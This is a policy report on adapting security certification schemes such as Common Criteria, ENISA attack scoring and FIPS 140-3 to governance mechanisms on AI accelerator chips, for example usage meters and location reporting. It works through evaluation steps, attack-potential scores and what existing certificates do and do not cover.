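# Security Certification as a Model for Certifying Governance Mechanisms on AI Chips

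## What would be certified, and how a security certificate is made

Security certification lets people rely on a product they cannot examine themselves. The maker of a smart card, a payment terminal or an encryption device writes down what the product protects and against whom. An accredited laboratory tests the product against that claim, and a separate authority reviews the laboratory's work and publishes a certificate. Common Criteria, an international standard, covers almost any kind of computing product. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard, covers cryptographic hardware and software, and the payment-card companies have their own schemes for terminals and cards.

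AI accelerators are the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, that train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department have a reliable way to find out who holds a chip once it has gone abroad. Researchers and legislators have therefore proposed governance mechanisms, which are functions built into the accelerator or its server that report, prove or limit how the chip is used. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) counts three chip-security bills under consideration for the US defence bill. These mechanisms are useful only if outsiders can trust them, and the chip's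 owners are the people best placed to falsify them.

### What the mechanisms would do

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of mechanism. One is usage accounting, in which a chip produces signed measurements of how much computation it has done. A developer could use these to prove that a training run stayed under a legal threshold, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations above which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. Another is cluster configuration checks, which establish which accelerators have fast connections to one another. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators working together, so a developer could understate the computation by reporting on only part of the cluster.

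In location reporting, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the chip takes to return a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. In offline licensing, a signed licence lets the chip do a set amount of work, after which it slows down or stops until its operator obtains another licence.

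Usage accounting and location reporting only produce evidence that somebody must then act on, while offline licensing acts on the chip directly. Cluster checks could do either, by reporting which chips are connected or by blocking connections beyond a cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, but for certification the most important distinction is between reporting and enforcing, because the two fail differently. A broken reporting mechanism leaves a regulator with a false record, whereas a broken enforcement mechanism may let unlicensed work run or shut down a paying customer who has done nothing wrong. O'Gara and colleagues note that even a small rate of false alarms could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips.

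Reporting is already in commercial use. Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool in 2025 that, according to The Decoder, infers a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers could initially choose whether to install it, but *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require it for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Enforcement has met much more resistance. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes the company's assurance that its GPUs contain no kill switches. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia called secret backdoors "dangerous vulnerabilities" when it rejected kill switches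 in August 2025. The location bill then before Congress would not have mandated kill switches.

### The usage meter

One mechanism that might be certified is a usage meter, a small security module on an accelerator that signs a count of the work the chip has done and stops the chip when its licence runs out. The meter both reports and enforces, so it raises most of the problems a certifier would face. It is not yet a product. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to build and four more years to come into wide use.

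Suppose also that a regulator licenses the chip for 2.6 quadrillion clock cycles, about thirty days at one gigahertz. James Petrie's licensing design, which O'Gara and colleagues review, counts clock cycles because they are fairly easy to track and are a good proxy for the number of operations. The regulator writes the chip's identity number and a sequence number into the licence and signs it. The meter's firmware, its built-in software, checks the signature against the regulator's public key. It rejects a licence that was issued to another chip or that this chip has already used.

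Once counting starts, the counter must only ever go up, and it must keep its value when the power goes off. This is hard because memory that survives a power cut is slow to write and wears out. A designer might keep the running count in fast memory and copy it to permanent memory once an hour. An owner could then cut the power just before each copy, leaving most of an hour's work uncounted each time. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the last value as the power fails.

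The meter also needs a clock that keeps real time. Without one, an owner could stockpile a year of licences and use them all in a month across many chips. A key store, isolated from the rest of the accelerator, holds the private key the meter uses to sign its reports.

The last part is the link to the compute units, the circuits that do the arithmetic. It carries the count to the meter and the order to slow down or stop back to the units. In one scheme Ansari describes, a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The link is easy to overlook and may be the most important part to examine. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a cryptographic module can work perfectly and still give an untrustworthy output if somebody has corrupted its input. For example, a meter that received only every second pulse would put a valid signature on half the true count.

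Designers disagree about where to put these mechanisms. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has counters for operations and memory traffic. Adapting them would be cheapest, but they exist for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari judges this approach the weakest against a determined attacker. Petrie's design spreads thousands of tiny licence-checking blocks over the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes putting a separate "guarantee processor" between the accelerator and the outside world and enclosing both. This concentrates the defences in one place, so their failure would be more serious.

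*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the control of AI agents, points out that a licence has to be in units that hardware can count, such as operations or running time. A signed report can show that a particular model used a particular amount of computation, but no version of the meter could measure whether the result was harmful, so no certificate for the meter could cover that.

### Why a signed report needs something behind it

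The meter reports its count in an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and state that an outsider can check. The meter computes a hash of its firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the hash and the count with its private key. The outsider checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the hash with the approved firmware's hash.

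Attestation is close to secure boot, the feature by which a computer loads only software that its manufacturer has signed, but the two need different protection. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that secure boot depends on a public key that nobody can overwrite, whereas attestation depends on a private key that nobody can read. The usage meter needs both protections, because an owner who replaced the regulator's public key could issue their own licences for the chip, and one who copied the meter's private key could make an ordinary computer report any count they chose.

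Each stage of the meter's start-up checks the next before handing over control. The checking starts with a part that nothing else has checked, called the root of trust, which is often a small piece of code fixed permanently in the chip. A root in hardware is hard to alter, which also makes it hard for its maker to patch, and Ruiloba Portilla advises keeping it as small and simple as possible.

A valid signature proves that somebody used the right key, but not that the key is still only inside the chip or that the approved firmware counts correctly. Those facts depend on how the device was designed and manufactured, and certification would involve establishing them beforehand by taking specimens apart.

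Much of the job concerns physical protection, for which engineers use three terms that are easy to confuse. Tamper evidence means that an inspector can tell that somebody has opened the device, as with a seal that cannot be put back. Tamper resistance means that opening the device is difficult and expensive. Tamper response means that the device reacts, for instance by erasing its keys when a sensor in the enclosure detects a drill. A device can have any one of these without the others. A seal does not slow down a thief, and it is useless if no inspector ever visits. Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard against states, while Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that can withstand attacks by states.

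### An attacker who owns the chip

Most security hardware protects the owner of a device from somebody else. The secure chip in a phone, for example, guards the owner's data against a thief, and both the owner and the manufacturer want it to work. But with a governance mechanism, O'Gara and colleagues stress, the users themselves could be the attackers. An owner can work on the chip in private, buy a few extra chips and destroy them to learn how they are made, and keep trying for as long as the chips are useful, which O'Gara and colleagues put at around three years. According to CNAS, commercial mechanisms of this kind are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

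In location reporting, for example, a chip proves its identity with a key stored inside it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access could extract that key. A machine in a permitted country could then answer the location challenges while the real chip operated elsewhere.

How much protection is enough depends on the owner. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale based on attitude: some owners will spend little and dread discovery, some will spend heavily so long as they can stay hidden, and some do not care who finds out. Ansari ranks attackers by means instead. Companies trying to avoid licence costs would mostly look for flaws in the firmware. Well-funded groups could infer keys from the chip's power consumption or disturb its voltage at the moment it checks a licence. States have laboratories that can edit individual circuits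 with a beam of ions. (Common Criteria evaluators turn judgements of this sort into a points score.)

Ansari argues that state-level physical attacks do not scale, because even a rich government could not plausibly work through thousands of chips one at a time, and that the greater danger from states is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture. The argument is sound if every chip has its own key and the attacker has to extract each one. It is much weaker if laboratory work on one chip reveals a mistake in code that all the chips share, because the attacker may then be able to compromise the rest without a laboratory.

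The owner may also have some reason to distrust the meter. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues", citing claims that the company's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (statement quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies that its chips have such features. But a usage meter would be able to stop the chip, and a foreign buyer would want to know who can trigger a shutdown and what else the meter records. Petrie and colleagues respond by proposing that the whole design be open source. A rival could then read the plans, but would still need some assurance that the chips delivered match them.

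### From a written claim to a certificate

The details differ a good deal between schemes, but the steps for certifying the usage meter would come in roughly the same order under any of them.

The vendor begins by writing down its security claims in a document that Common Criteria calls the security target. In this case, the vendor might claim that an owner with physical access cannot lower the count, extract the signing key or keep the chip running without a licence. The rest of the process depends on these claims. If they covered only attacks over a network, the vendor could earn an accurate certificate for a meter that a technician can defeat with a soldering iron.

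The next step is to define the boundary, meaning the exact product and version under examination. Drawing it around only the security module would exclude the link to the compute units, so the certificate would cover the signature but the count would go untested. That boundary would still be a natural choice, because the module is small and resembles products that laboratories already know.

The vendor hires an accredited laboratory and gives it design documents, samples and, for deeper examinations, source code. The laboratory compares the design with the claim, runs tests and, where the scheme requires it, attacks the samples. It then writes a test report. Outsiders usually see only a shorter public document, because the full report can show attackers how to break the product.

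The report goes to a certification body, often part of a government, which can question the findings or ask the laboratory for more work. If satisfied, it issues the certificate and lists the product publicly. Certificates do not last indefinitely. O'Gara and colleagues observe that the microscopes and ion beams used in hardware attacks are becoming cheaper, so a test result may stop being true while the chip is still in service. New firmware can make the result outdated even sooner. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their guarantee processor might have to install an update about every three months, which is a problem for a certificate tied to one version.

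Certification involves four parties: the vendor, the laboratory, the certifier and the relying party, which is whoever uses the certificate to make a decision. The vendor pays the laboratory and often the certifier too. The relying party usually pays neither, although the vendor may have applied only because the relying party refuses uncertified products. The laboratory's income therefore comes from companies that want to pass, and the certifier's review is the main check on the laboratory.

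In an ordinary purchase, the relying party is also the customer, who wants the device to be secure and may pay more for it. With a usage meter, the customer is the one under suspicion, and the relying party is a regulator or a foreign government that may never handle the chip. Few buyers will pay extra for a stronger restraint on themselves, so the vendor has little commercial reason to make an ambitious security claim unless somebody provides an incentive. CNAS suggests doing so by exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions.

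Outside assurance already has several supporters. O'Gara and colleagues propose regular audits against standards modelled on FIPS and adapted to AI hardware. Nvidia, in its statement rejecting kill switches, called for independent validation and compliance with global cybersecurity standards. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that a third party certified by the US export-control bureau run the servers for location checks. That would certify the operator but not the chip, and a trustworthy operator can still receive false answers from a chip whose key someone has copied.

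A certificate for the usage meter has to cover the device itself and satisfy readers with opposite fears. To rely on it, a regulator needs to know how hard it would be for the owner to falsify the count, and whether the chips in the data centre are the same as the ones the laboratory tested. A rival government needs to know that the meter does nothing beyond what its maker has declared.

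## Taking a chip through a Common Criteria evaluation

Common Criteria is a catalogue of security requirements and a method for checking whether a product meets them. A vendor chooses the requirements that describe its product, and a laboratory then evaluates the product using a 471-page manual, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Because the vendor chooses the requirements, a new kind of product such as the usage meter can enter the scheme before anyone has written a standard for it.

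In October 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2025) used this process to certify a family of Infineon security controllers, which are small processors for smart cards. These controllers have to keep their keys secret from whoever holds the card, much as the meter's security module has to keep its signing key secret from the accelerator's owner.

BSI used CC:2022, the first major revision of the Common Criteria since 2017. A new Part 4 explains how to write evaluation methods for particular kinds of product, and a new Part 5, Common Criteria (2022), collects the ready-made packages of requirements. The revision also introduced "exact conformance", which stops an evaluation from going beyond the profile a product claims to meet, and "multi-assurance" evaluation, in which a laboratory examines some parts of a product more deeply than others. A vendor could use multi-assurance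 evaluation to have the meter's key store examined more closely than the rest.

The move to the 2022 edition is still under way. Common Criteria's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) lets vendors rely on profiles from the previous edition, version 3.1, until the end of 2027, and Infineon's profile dates from 2014. In March 2026, the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) complained that its members had to apply 263 pages of corrections alongside the new text. ISO (2026), which also publishes Common Criteria as an international standard, issued a newer edition of Part 5 in April.

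### Stating what the product protects

The vendor's security target starts with a security problem: what needs protecting, the threats to it, the rules the product must follow and assumptions about the product's environment. The vendor derives objectives from these and assigns each one either to the product or to its environment. The vendor then translates the product's objectives into functional requirements, which are precise statements of what the product does, and explains how the product meets each one.

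One threat to the usage meter is an owner who presents a licence that the chip has already used. The objective would be for the meter to accept each licence only once, and the catalogue in Part 2 of the standard has a matching requirement, replay detection (FPT_RPL). The catalogue also covers physical protection (FPT_PHP), but it has no requirement for counting a chip's arithmetic, so the vendor would have to define one, as the rules allow. Certifiers mark such a product "Part 2 extended", as they did with Infineon's controller.

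Few chip vendors write a security target from scratch. Infineon based its own on a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for a class of products, in this case security chips. A draft update of the profile, Eurosmart's *Security IC Platform Protection Profile* (2025), names Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales as the developers. The companies being evaluated therefore have a large say in what they must prove, although BSI had to certify the profile before anyone could use it.

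Infineon's security target assigns some objectives to the chip's environment. For example, it makes the customer's software developers responsible for treating keys properly, and gives them security guidelines to follow. That is reasonable for a bank card, because the bank wants the card to be secure. But the usage meter's environment is a data centre run by the owner it is supposed to restrain, so any protection that depended on the owner's cooperation would be worthless.

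### Seven depths of examination

Functional requirements describe the product, while assurance requirements describe the evidence the vendor must supply and the checks the evaluator must make. The assurance requirements cover the design, the user guidance, the product's life cycle from development to delivery, the security target, functional tests and vulnerability analysis. An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a package that sets how demanding the requirements are in each of these areas, and each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

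| Level | What the evaluator receives | What the evaluator does | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product as sold, user guidance and a basic description of its interfaces | Tests the product against the description and tries weaknesses known from public sources | Basic |
| EAL2 | Also a basic design and the vendor's test results | Repeats a sample of the vendor's tests and searches the design for weaknesses | Basic |
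| EAL3 | Also a fuller design and an analysis of how much the vendor's tests cover | Also checks security at the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Also a modular design, and the source code or circuit design | Also searches the implementation for weaknesses | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Also a design in semi-formal notation, which has fixed rules | Checks that the internals are well structured and searches for weaknesses methodically | Moderate |
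| EAL6 | Also a mathematical model of selected security rules | Checks that the internals are as simple as possible and makes a more advanced search | High |
| EAL7 | Also mathematical descriptions of the interfaces and the high-level design | Repeats all the vendor's tests | High |

Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level a vendor is likely to reach economically with an existing product line. For EAL5 and above, a designer usually has to plan for the evaluation from the start.

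The security target defines the product's boundary and claims, and the EAL sets only how thoroughly the laboratory checks them. A meter whose boundary left out the link to the compute units could therefore still reach EAL7. High levels encourage narrow boundaries, because mathematical analysis is practical only for small designs, and Common Criteria limits EAL7 in practice to products with "tightly focused security functionality". A regulator would learn more from an EAL4 evaluation of the whole path from the compute units to the signed report than from an EAL7 evaluation of that meter.

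Vendors may also strengthen a single requirement without moving up a level. Certificates show this with the word "augmented" or a plus sign. For example, a vendor could combine the design evidence of EAL4 with the attack testing of EAL6 by adding the vulnerability requirement AVA_VAN.5. The AVA_VAN number is therefore more informative than the EAL for a device that an attacker physically possesses.

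### How evaluators score an attack

AVA_VAN has five levels. At AVA_VAN.1 the evaluator looks up published weaknesses and tries them on the product. From AVA_VAN.2 upwards the evaluator also uses the vendor's documents to look for new ones, and from AVA_VAN.3 those documents include the implementation. The evaluator assumes an attacker with Basic attack potential at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, Enhanced-Basic at AVA_VAN.3, Moderate at AVA_VAN.4 and High at AVA_VAN.5.

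These words stand for ranges of points. When an evaluator finds an attack that works, they score how much it demands of the attacker, and the product passes only if even its easiest attack scores high enough. Europe has a special version of the method for smart cards, set out in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). (ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.)

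ENISA's method scores every attack in two phases. Identification covers all the work of finding the attack, up to a successful demonstration and a set of written instructions. In exploitation, a different attacker repeats the attack by following those instructions on another copy of the device. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, notes that the general Common Criteria method combines the two phases. Smart-card companies wanted them scored separately because a card issuer needs to know what happens once somebody publishes the instructions online.

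The evaluator adds up points for six factors. In each pair below, the first number is for finding the attack and the second for repeating it.

| Factor | Points (finding / repeating) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
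| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9/not usable |
| Samples of the product | Under 10, 0/0; under 30, 1/2; under 100, 2/4; over 100, 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (finding only) |

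A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust its settings, and an expert can invent or adapt one. "Restricted" knowledge is what a vendor shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and "critical" knowledge is limited to teams inside the company that strictly need it. Equipment counts as standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised if it costs up to €200,000, and bespoke if it costs more. A high-end graphics card is standard.

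Special test samples are copies of the chip that run the evaluator's own software or contain keys the evaluator already knows. They speed up the work, but a real attacker might not be able to get them. The evaluator therefore estimates the score with and without them, and normally uses the lower score.

The two totals are then added. A sum of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers with Basic potential, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. A product that scores below 16 gets no rating.

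An attack can also be so demanding that it counts as "not practical", which automatically gives a High rating. ENISA suggests three to five years as a general time limit, but prefers to decide case by case. If the vendor expects to build *n* devices, finding an attack becomes impractical at 2,000 samples or at *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower. Repeating it becomes impractical at 500 samples or at *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³), whichever is lower. With 20,000 devices, the limits are 1,025 and 248. With a million accelerators, they would be 2,000 and 500. ENISA tells evaluators to consider what samples cost, but the points depend only on the number of samples, so using nine accelerators scores zero points, the same as using nine bank cards.

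Suppose a laboratory extracts the signing key from a usage meter, and every meter has a different key. The evaluator might score the attack as follows.

| Factor | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over a month: 5 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 30: 1 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
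| Special test samples | Not needed: 0 | Does not apply |
| Total | 16 | 10 |

The sum is 26, which is in the Moderate range. If this is the easiest attack, the meter passes AVA_VAN.4 and fails AVA_VAN.5.

The meter would fail AVA_VAN.3 if the same work revealed a secret that all the meters share. The attack instructions could then include the secret, so ENISA would give no points for repeating the attack, and the score would fall to 16.

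Publishing the whole design, as Petrie and colleagues propose, would also lower the score, because restricted knowledge would become public. Even if nothing else about the original attack changed, its score would fall by two points to 24, and the meter would no longer pass AVA_VAN.4.

The biggest difficulty for a regulator is that the combined score hides how the phases differ. Suppose an attack scores 25 points because finding it takes experts in several fields more than a month, using critical knowledge, up to 100 samples and bespoke equipment. If a proficient technician can then repeat it in less than a day with standard equipment, that adds another 7. The total of 32 earns a High rating, even though any proficient technician with the instructions could defeat one chip after another cheaply. A regulator worried about large-scale evasion should ask for the two scores separately, since the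 laboratory has to calculate both anyway.

### From the laboratory to the certificate

TÜV Informationstechnik, a German company that BSI recognises for this work, evaluated Infineon's chip. Its evaluators repeated Infineon's tests with different settings and equipment, and ran additional tests. They inspected the layout of the security features in the design data and on the finished chip. Then they attacked the chip, physically tampering with it in some tests and leaving it unaltered in others.

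Evaluators also examine how a chip is developed, made and delivered. BSI's report on the Infineon controller lists the logistics sites that ship it, in Singapore, Shanghai and Großostheim, Germany. These checks make it harder for an outsider to insert a backdoor during manufacture, which is the threat from states that worries Ansari most. They protect less against the vendor itself. The layout inspections BSI describes concerned the declared security features, and looking for undeclared circuits would be a different task.

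Evaluators cannot complete every attack they try. According to ENISA, they rarely spend more than three months attacking a product, and may use partial results to estimate how long a full attack would take. For instance, an evaluator who has recovered part of a key can work out the time needed to recover the rest. The vendor may challenge the score, and if the vendor and evaluator cannot agree, the certification body decides.

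The certification body follows the whole evaluation so that different laboratories apply the criteria in the same way. In this case BSI compared the results with those of other evaluations, then wrote the public report and issued the certificate. The controller reached EAL6 augmented by two requirements, one on correcting flaws after release and one on testing.

The certificate covers chips with five identifiers, all at a single design stage and made at one TSMC factory in Taiwan, with either of two firmware versions and an optional cryptographic library. It confirms that the controller protects its memory from snooping and modification, separates software with different privileges and generates random numbers properly. The evaluation found no attack within the High range that would succeed if the customer takes all the measures Infineon requires.

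BSI did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms in this procedure. The evaluation also does not cover the operating system and applications that a customer loads onto the controller. BSI states that the certificate is not an endorsement or a warranty.

The certificate is valid for five years, until September 2030. During that time Infineon must tell BSI immediately about any vulnerability that it or anybody else finds, and BSI can revoke the certificate. BSI recommends regular reassessment, for example once a year, when other certificates depend on this one.

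If the vendor changes the product, it can apply to extend the certificate. BSI handles some changes through a short maintenance procedure and others through recertification, in which the laboratory reuses old results and focuses on what is new. The October certificate was a recertification of one from earlier in 2025. Infineon had added a chip identifier and claimed more cryptographic functions, including two designed to withstand quantum computers. The firmware, software and guidance stayed the same. Because a certificate's scope depends on what the vendor claims, functions already in the product became certified only once Infineon had added them to the security target.

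### Building on a chip that already has a certificate

A bank card contains a chip from one company, an operating system from another and perhaps a payment application from a third. Composite evaluation lets each company build on the results for the layer below, instead of having a laboratory examine the whole card from scratch.

The laboratory that evaluated the chip writes a special report for the laboratory that will evaluate a product built on it. This report contains details that the public one leaves out, and the certification scheme controls who receives it. The second laboratory uses it to check that the product's software follows the chip's security guidance. It does not repeat the tests on the chip, but it attacks the chip and software together, because software can undo the chip's protection, for example by omitting a countermeasure that the guidance requires. For the attack testing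 at AVA_VAN.5, ENISA allows about three person-months for a new chip and one to three for a product built on a certified one.

A meter vendor could put its counting and licensing firmware on a certified controller such as Infineon's. The key storage, random number generation and much of the physical protection would already have evaluation evidence, so the laboratory could concentrate on whether the firmware counts correctly and rejects used licences. The connection from the controller to the compute units would still need its own evaluation, because no smart-card certificate covers such a connection.

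If the vendor built the meter into the accelerator, the results would be harder to reuse, because the meter would be new hardware and the certificate applies to Infineon's chip from its own production line. Evaluators do have some guidance for this arrangement, since BSI's list of documents for the Infineon evaluation includes 2021 rules on secure subsystems inside larger chips.

### Which countries accept the result

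The governments that run Common Criteria schemes recognise one another's certificates so that vendors need not repeat evaluations in every country. The worldwide agreement, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, covers only evaluations up to EAL2, optionally with added requirements for correcting flaws, and evaluations against profiles written by an international group of governments, companies and laboratories. In a country that belongs only to this arrangement, the authorities have to recognise Infineon's EAL6 certificate only up to EAL2, so they need not give credit for its most demanding attack tests.

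A European agreement called SOG-IS goes further. Its members recognise most products up to EAL4 and accept higher levels in two technical domains, "smart cards and similar devices" and "hardware devices with security boxes". The scope of recognition can be confusing. BSI (2025) certified another Infineon controller in July under the old edition, and SOG-IS recognition covers all its requirements. A label on the front of the October certificate limits recognition to EAL4, but the accompanying report refers to the requirements for the smart-card domain.

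The usage meter could belong to either domain. A security module on a chip resembles a smart card, but the sealed enclosure around an accelerator that Petrie and colleagues propose is closer to a security box. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) has a separate scoring method that adds a factor for the window of opportunity, which is how long an attacker can work on the device. An owner has all the time they want, so this factor would presumably add nothing to the score.

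The EU has since turned the European approach into law. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* describes a voluntary scheme, based on SOG-IS practice, that has applied since February 2025. The scheme sorts certificates by resistance to attack rather than by EAL. It has two assurance levels, "substantial" for products at AVA_VAN.1 or 2 and "high" for those at AVA_VAN.3 to 5. An amendment in December 2025 brought the current smart-card scoring method into force.

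The United States prefers to drop high EALs and have every product of one type meet the same profile exactly. Under exact conformance, a vendor cannot omit a mandatory requirement, add one that the profile does not allow, or augment an EAL. Canada leans the same way, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page advises system designers to match their needs to existing profiles. The contrast is visible in sec-certs' *Common Criteria* listing, a public database of certificates, which in mid-2026 included French smart-card products at EAL4+ and EAL5+ with five-year certificates and an American-certified network switch at EAL1 with a two-year one.

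Exact conformance makes results easier to compare, since every laboratory runs the same prescribed checks and a product that fails one normally fails the evaluation. It also gives evaluators less freedom to devise their own attacks. Eurosmart (2019), whose members sell highly certified chips and so have an interest in the matter, contrasts the expert attacks used in high-level evaluations with the "push-button" testing usual at low levels.

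The internationally agreed profile for dedicated security components comes close to covering the usage meter. These components are separate blocks inside a device that store and use keys. *Evaluation Activities for collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (Dedicated Security Component iTC, 2024) includes checks for physical protection, a root of trust and the prevention of replayed messages. A certificate against this profile would be recognized worldwide, but its vulnerability testing is at AVA_VAN.1, far below the level used for the Infineon controller. A vendor claiming exact conformance could not raise that level or add a requirement that the meter count correctly, so the meter would need its own profile.

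## Validating a chip's cryptography under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the current US Federal Information Processing Standard for cryptographic products. It sets one list of requirements for all vendors, who choose only which of four levels to aim for, whereas Common Criteria lets vendors decide what to claim about their products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The two governments announced the programme in 1995 and have since validated more than 5,000 products.

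US federal agencies create a steady demand for certificates because they have to use validated products when they need cryptography. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* compares data encrypted with an unvalidated product to unprotected plaintext. A regulator could create similar demand for usage meters by refusing export licences for chips without a certificate.

A FIPS laboratory checks that the product conforms to each listed requirement but, unlike a Common Criteria evaluator, does not score how hard an attack would be. ISO (2025), which publishes the underlying requirements as ISO/IEC 19790, warns that conformity is not sufficient to ensure that a product is secure.

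### What goes inside the boundary

FIPS 140-3 covers cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware, software or firmware inside a defined boundary that performs functions such as encryption and signing, and it can be a whole product or one component. NIST (2026) counted 182 modules in its review process in late November, including radios, encrypted drives and the security devices for Pitney Bowes and Quadient postage meters. A postage meter resembles the usage meter in that the customer keeps the device and would profit if it undercounted.

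The usage meter's private key, signing code and random number generator would all belong inside the boundary, as would the code that checks licences and the regulator's public key. The vendor could also include the counter and the clock. IBM's 4765 security card has a clock and permanent memory inside its module, according to Cryptsoft, a software company that keeps copies of old certificate listings.

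The chip's compute units would probably stay outside the validated boundary. NIST allows a vendor to validate one block of a larger chip, as Micron and Samsung were doing with storage chips in November, and vendors have good reason to keep that block small. Oracle's *FIPS 140-3 Kernel Module Implementation* (2026) describes how the company shrank its module so that the boundary would no longer change every time it rebuilt its operating system kernel.

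As under Common Criteria, a small boundary would leave the count untested. Under FIPS, though, a larger boundary would not solve the problem, because it would only bring the link to the compute units under the physical protection requirements. No level of FIPS 140-3 requires the count to be correct, the meter to refuse a used licence, or the chip to stop when its licence runs out.

The public listing could mislead a regulator about what was tested. Vendors write the module descriptions themselves, and NIST's *Validated Modules* cautions that the agencies have not verified them. A vendor could therefore call its module a usage meter on an official certificate page even if nobody had tested the metering. The programme also does not assess a module's supply chain or who owns the supplier, so the certificate would do little to reassure a foreign buyer who suspected a backdoor.

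### From algorithm tests to a certificate

The laboratory first tests the algorithms. For example, it runs the meter's signing code on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones.

The next step is the entropy assessment. Entropy is a measure of unpredictability, and a module needs unpredictable random numbers because an attacker who can guess them may be able to work out its keys. The laboratory collects raw output from the module's source of randomness, runs it through a statistical tool and submits the data with a report explaining why the source should be unpredictable. Two government reviewers check the submission. Since 2022 NIST has issued a separate certificate for each entropy source, which the vendor can reuse in other modules.

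The usage meter's owner controls its temperature and power supply, and might try changing them to make its random numbers less random. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, testing physical noise sources under several operating conditions is only strongly recommended until the end of 2026 and required after that.

The laboratory then tests the module as a whole, following ISO/IEC 24759, a companion standard that breaks the requirements into statements that must be true of the module. For each statement, the standard lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the checks the tester must perform. If the module fails a check, the vendor corrects the fault and resubmits the module. A certificate therefore shows that the final version passed, but not how many attempts it took.

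After testing, the laboratory sends its results to the two governments with a signed letter recommending validation. Reviewers send back comments, which the laboratory answers with the vendor's help, until the reviewers are satisfied. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) limits each module's review to 24 months. After that the agencies may drop the module, in which case the vendor has to start again.

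Finally, NIST and the Canadian Centre assign a certificate number and publish an entry online. The entry links to the module's security policy, in which the vendor describes the module, its protections and the rules for using it. The certificate normally stays active for five years. NIST also grants two-year interim validations, which it introduced in 2024 to help clear a backlog.

Only NIST reviews products that fall under US arms-export rules, and their public entries leave out the names of the vendor and the module. If the US government ever put the usage meter in that category, a foreign government would learn almost nothing from the meter's certificate.

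### Reading the public lists

Outsiders can track a module's progress through three lists: one for modules in laboratory testing, one for modules under government review, and a database of issued certificates. In the status names below, "CMVP" refers to the validation programme.

| List | Status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory testing | Implementation Under Test | The laboratory has a contract, the module and its documents, and is testing |
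| Government review | Cost Recovery | Testing is complete and NIST is collecting its fee |
| Government review | Pending Resubmission | Reviewers have made a quick check and the laboratory is dealing with their comments |
| Government review | Pending Review | The submission is waiting for reviewers to have time |
| Government review | Review | Reviewers are reading the submission and preparing comments |
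| Government review | Comment Resolution – Lab | The laboratory is answering comments, sometimes with more testing |
| Government review | Comment Resolution – CMVP | Reviewers are considering the answers |
| Government review | Finalization | Both sides are making a last check |
| Government review | On Hold | Work has stopped, for instance because of an unpaid fee or 90 days without a reply from the laboratory |
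| Certificates | Active | Agencies may use the module in new and existing systems |
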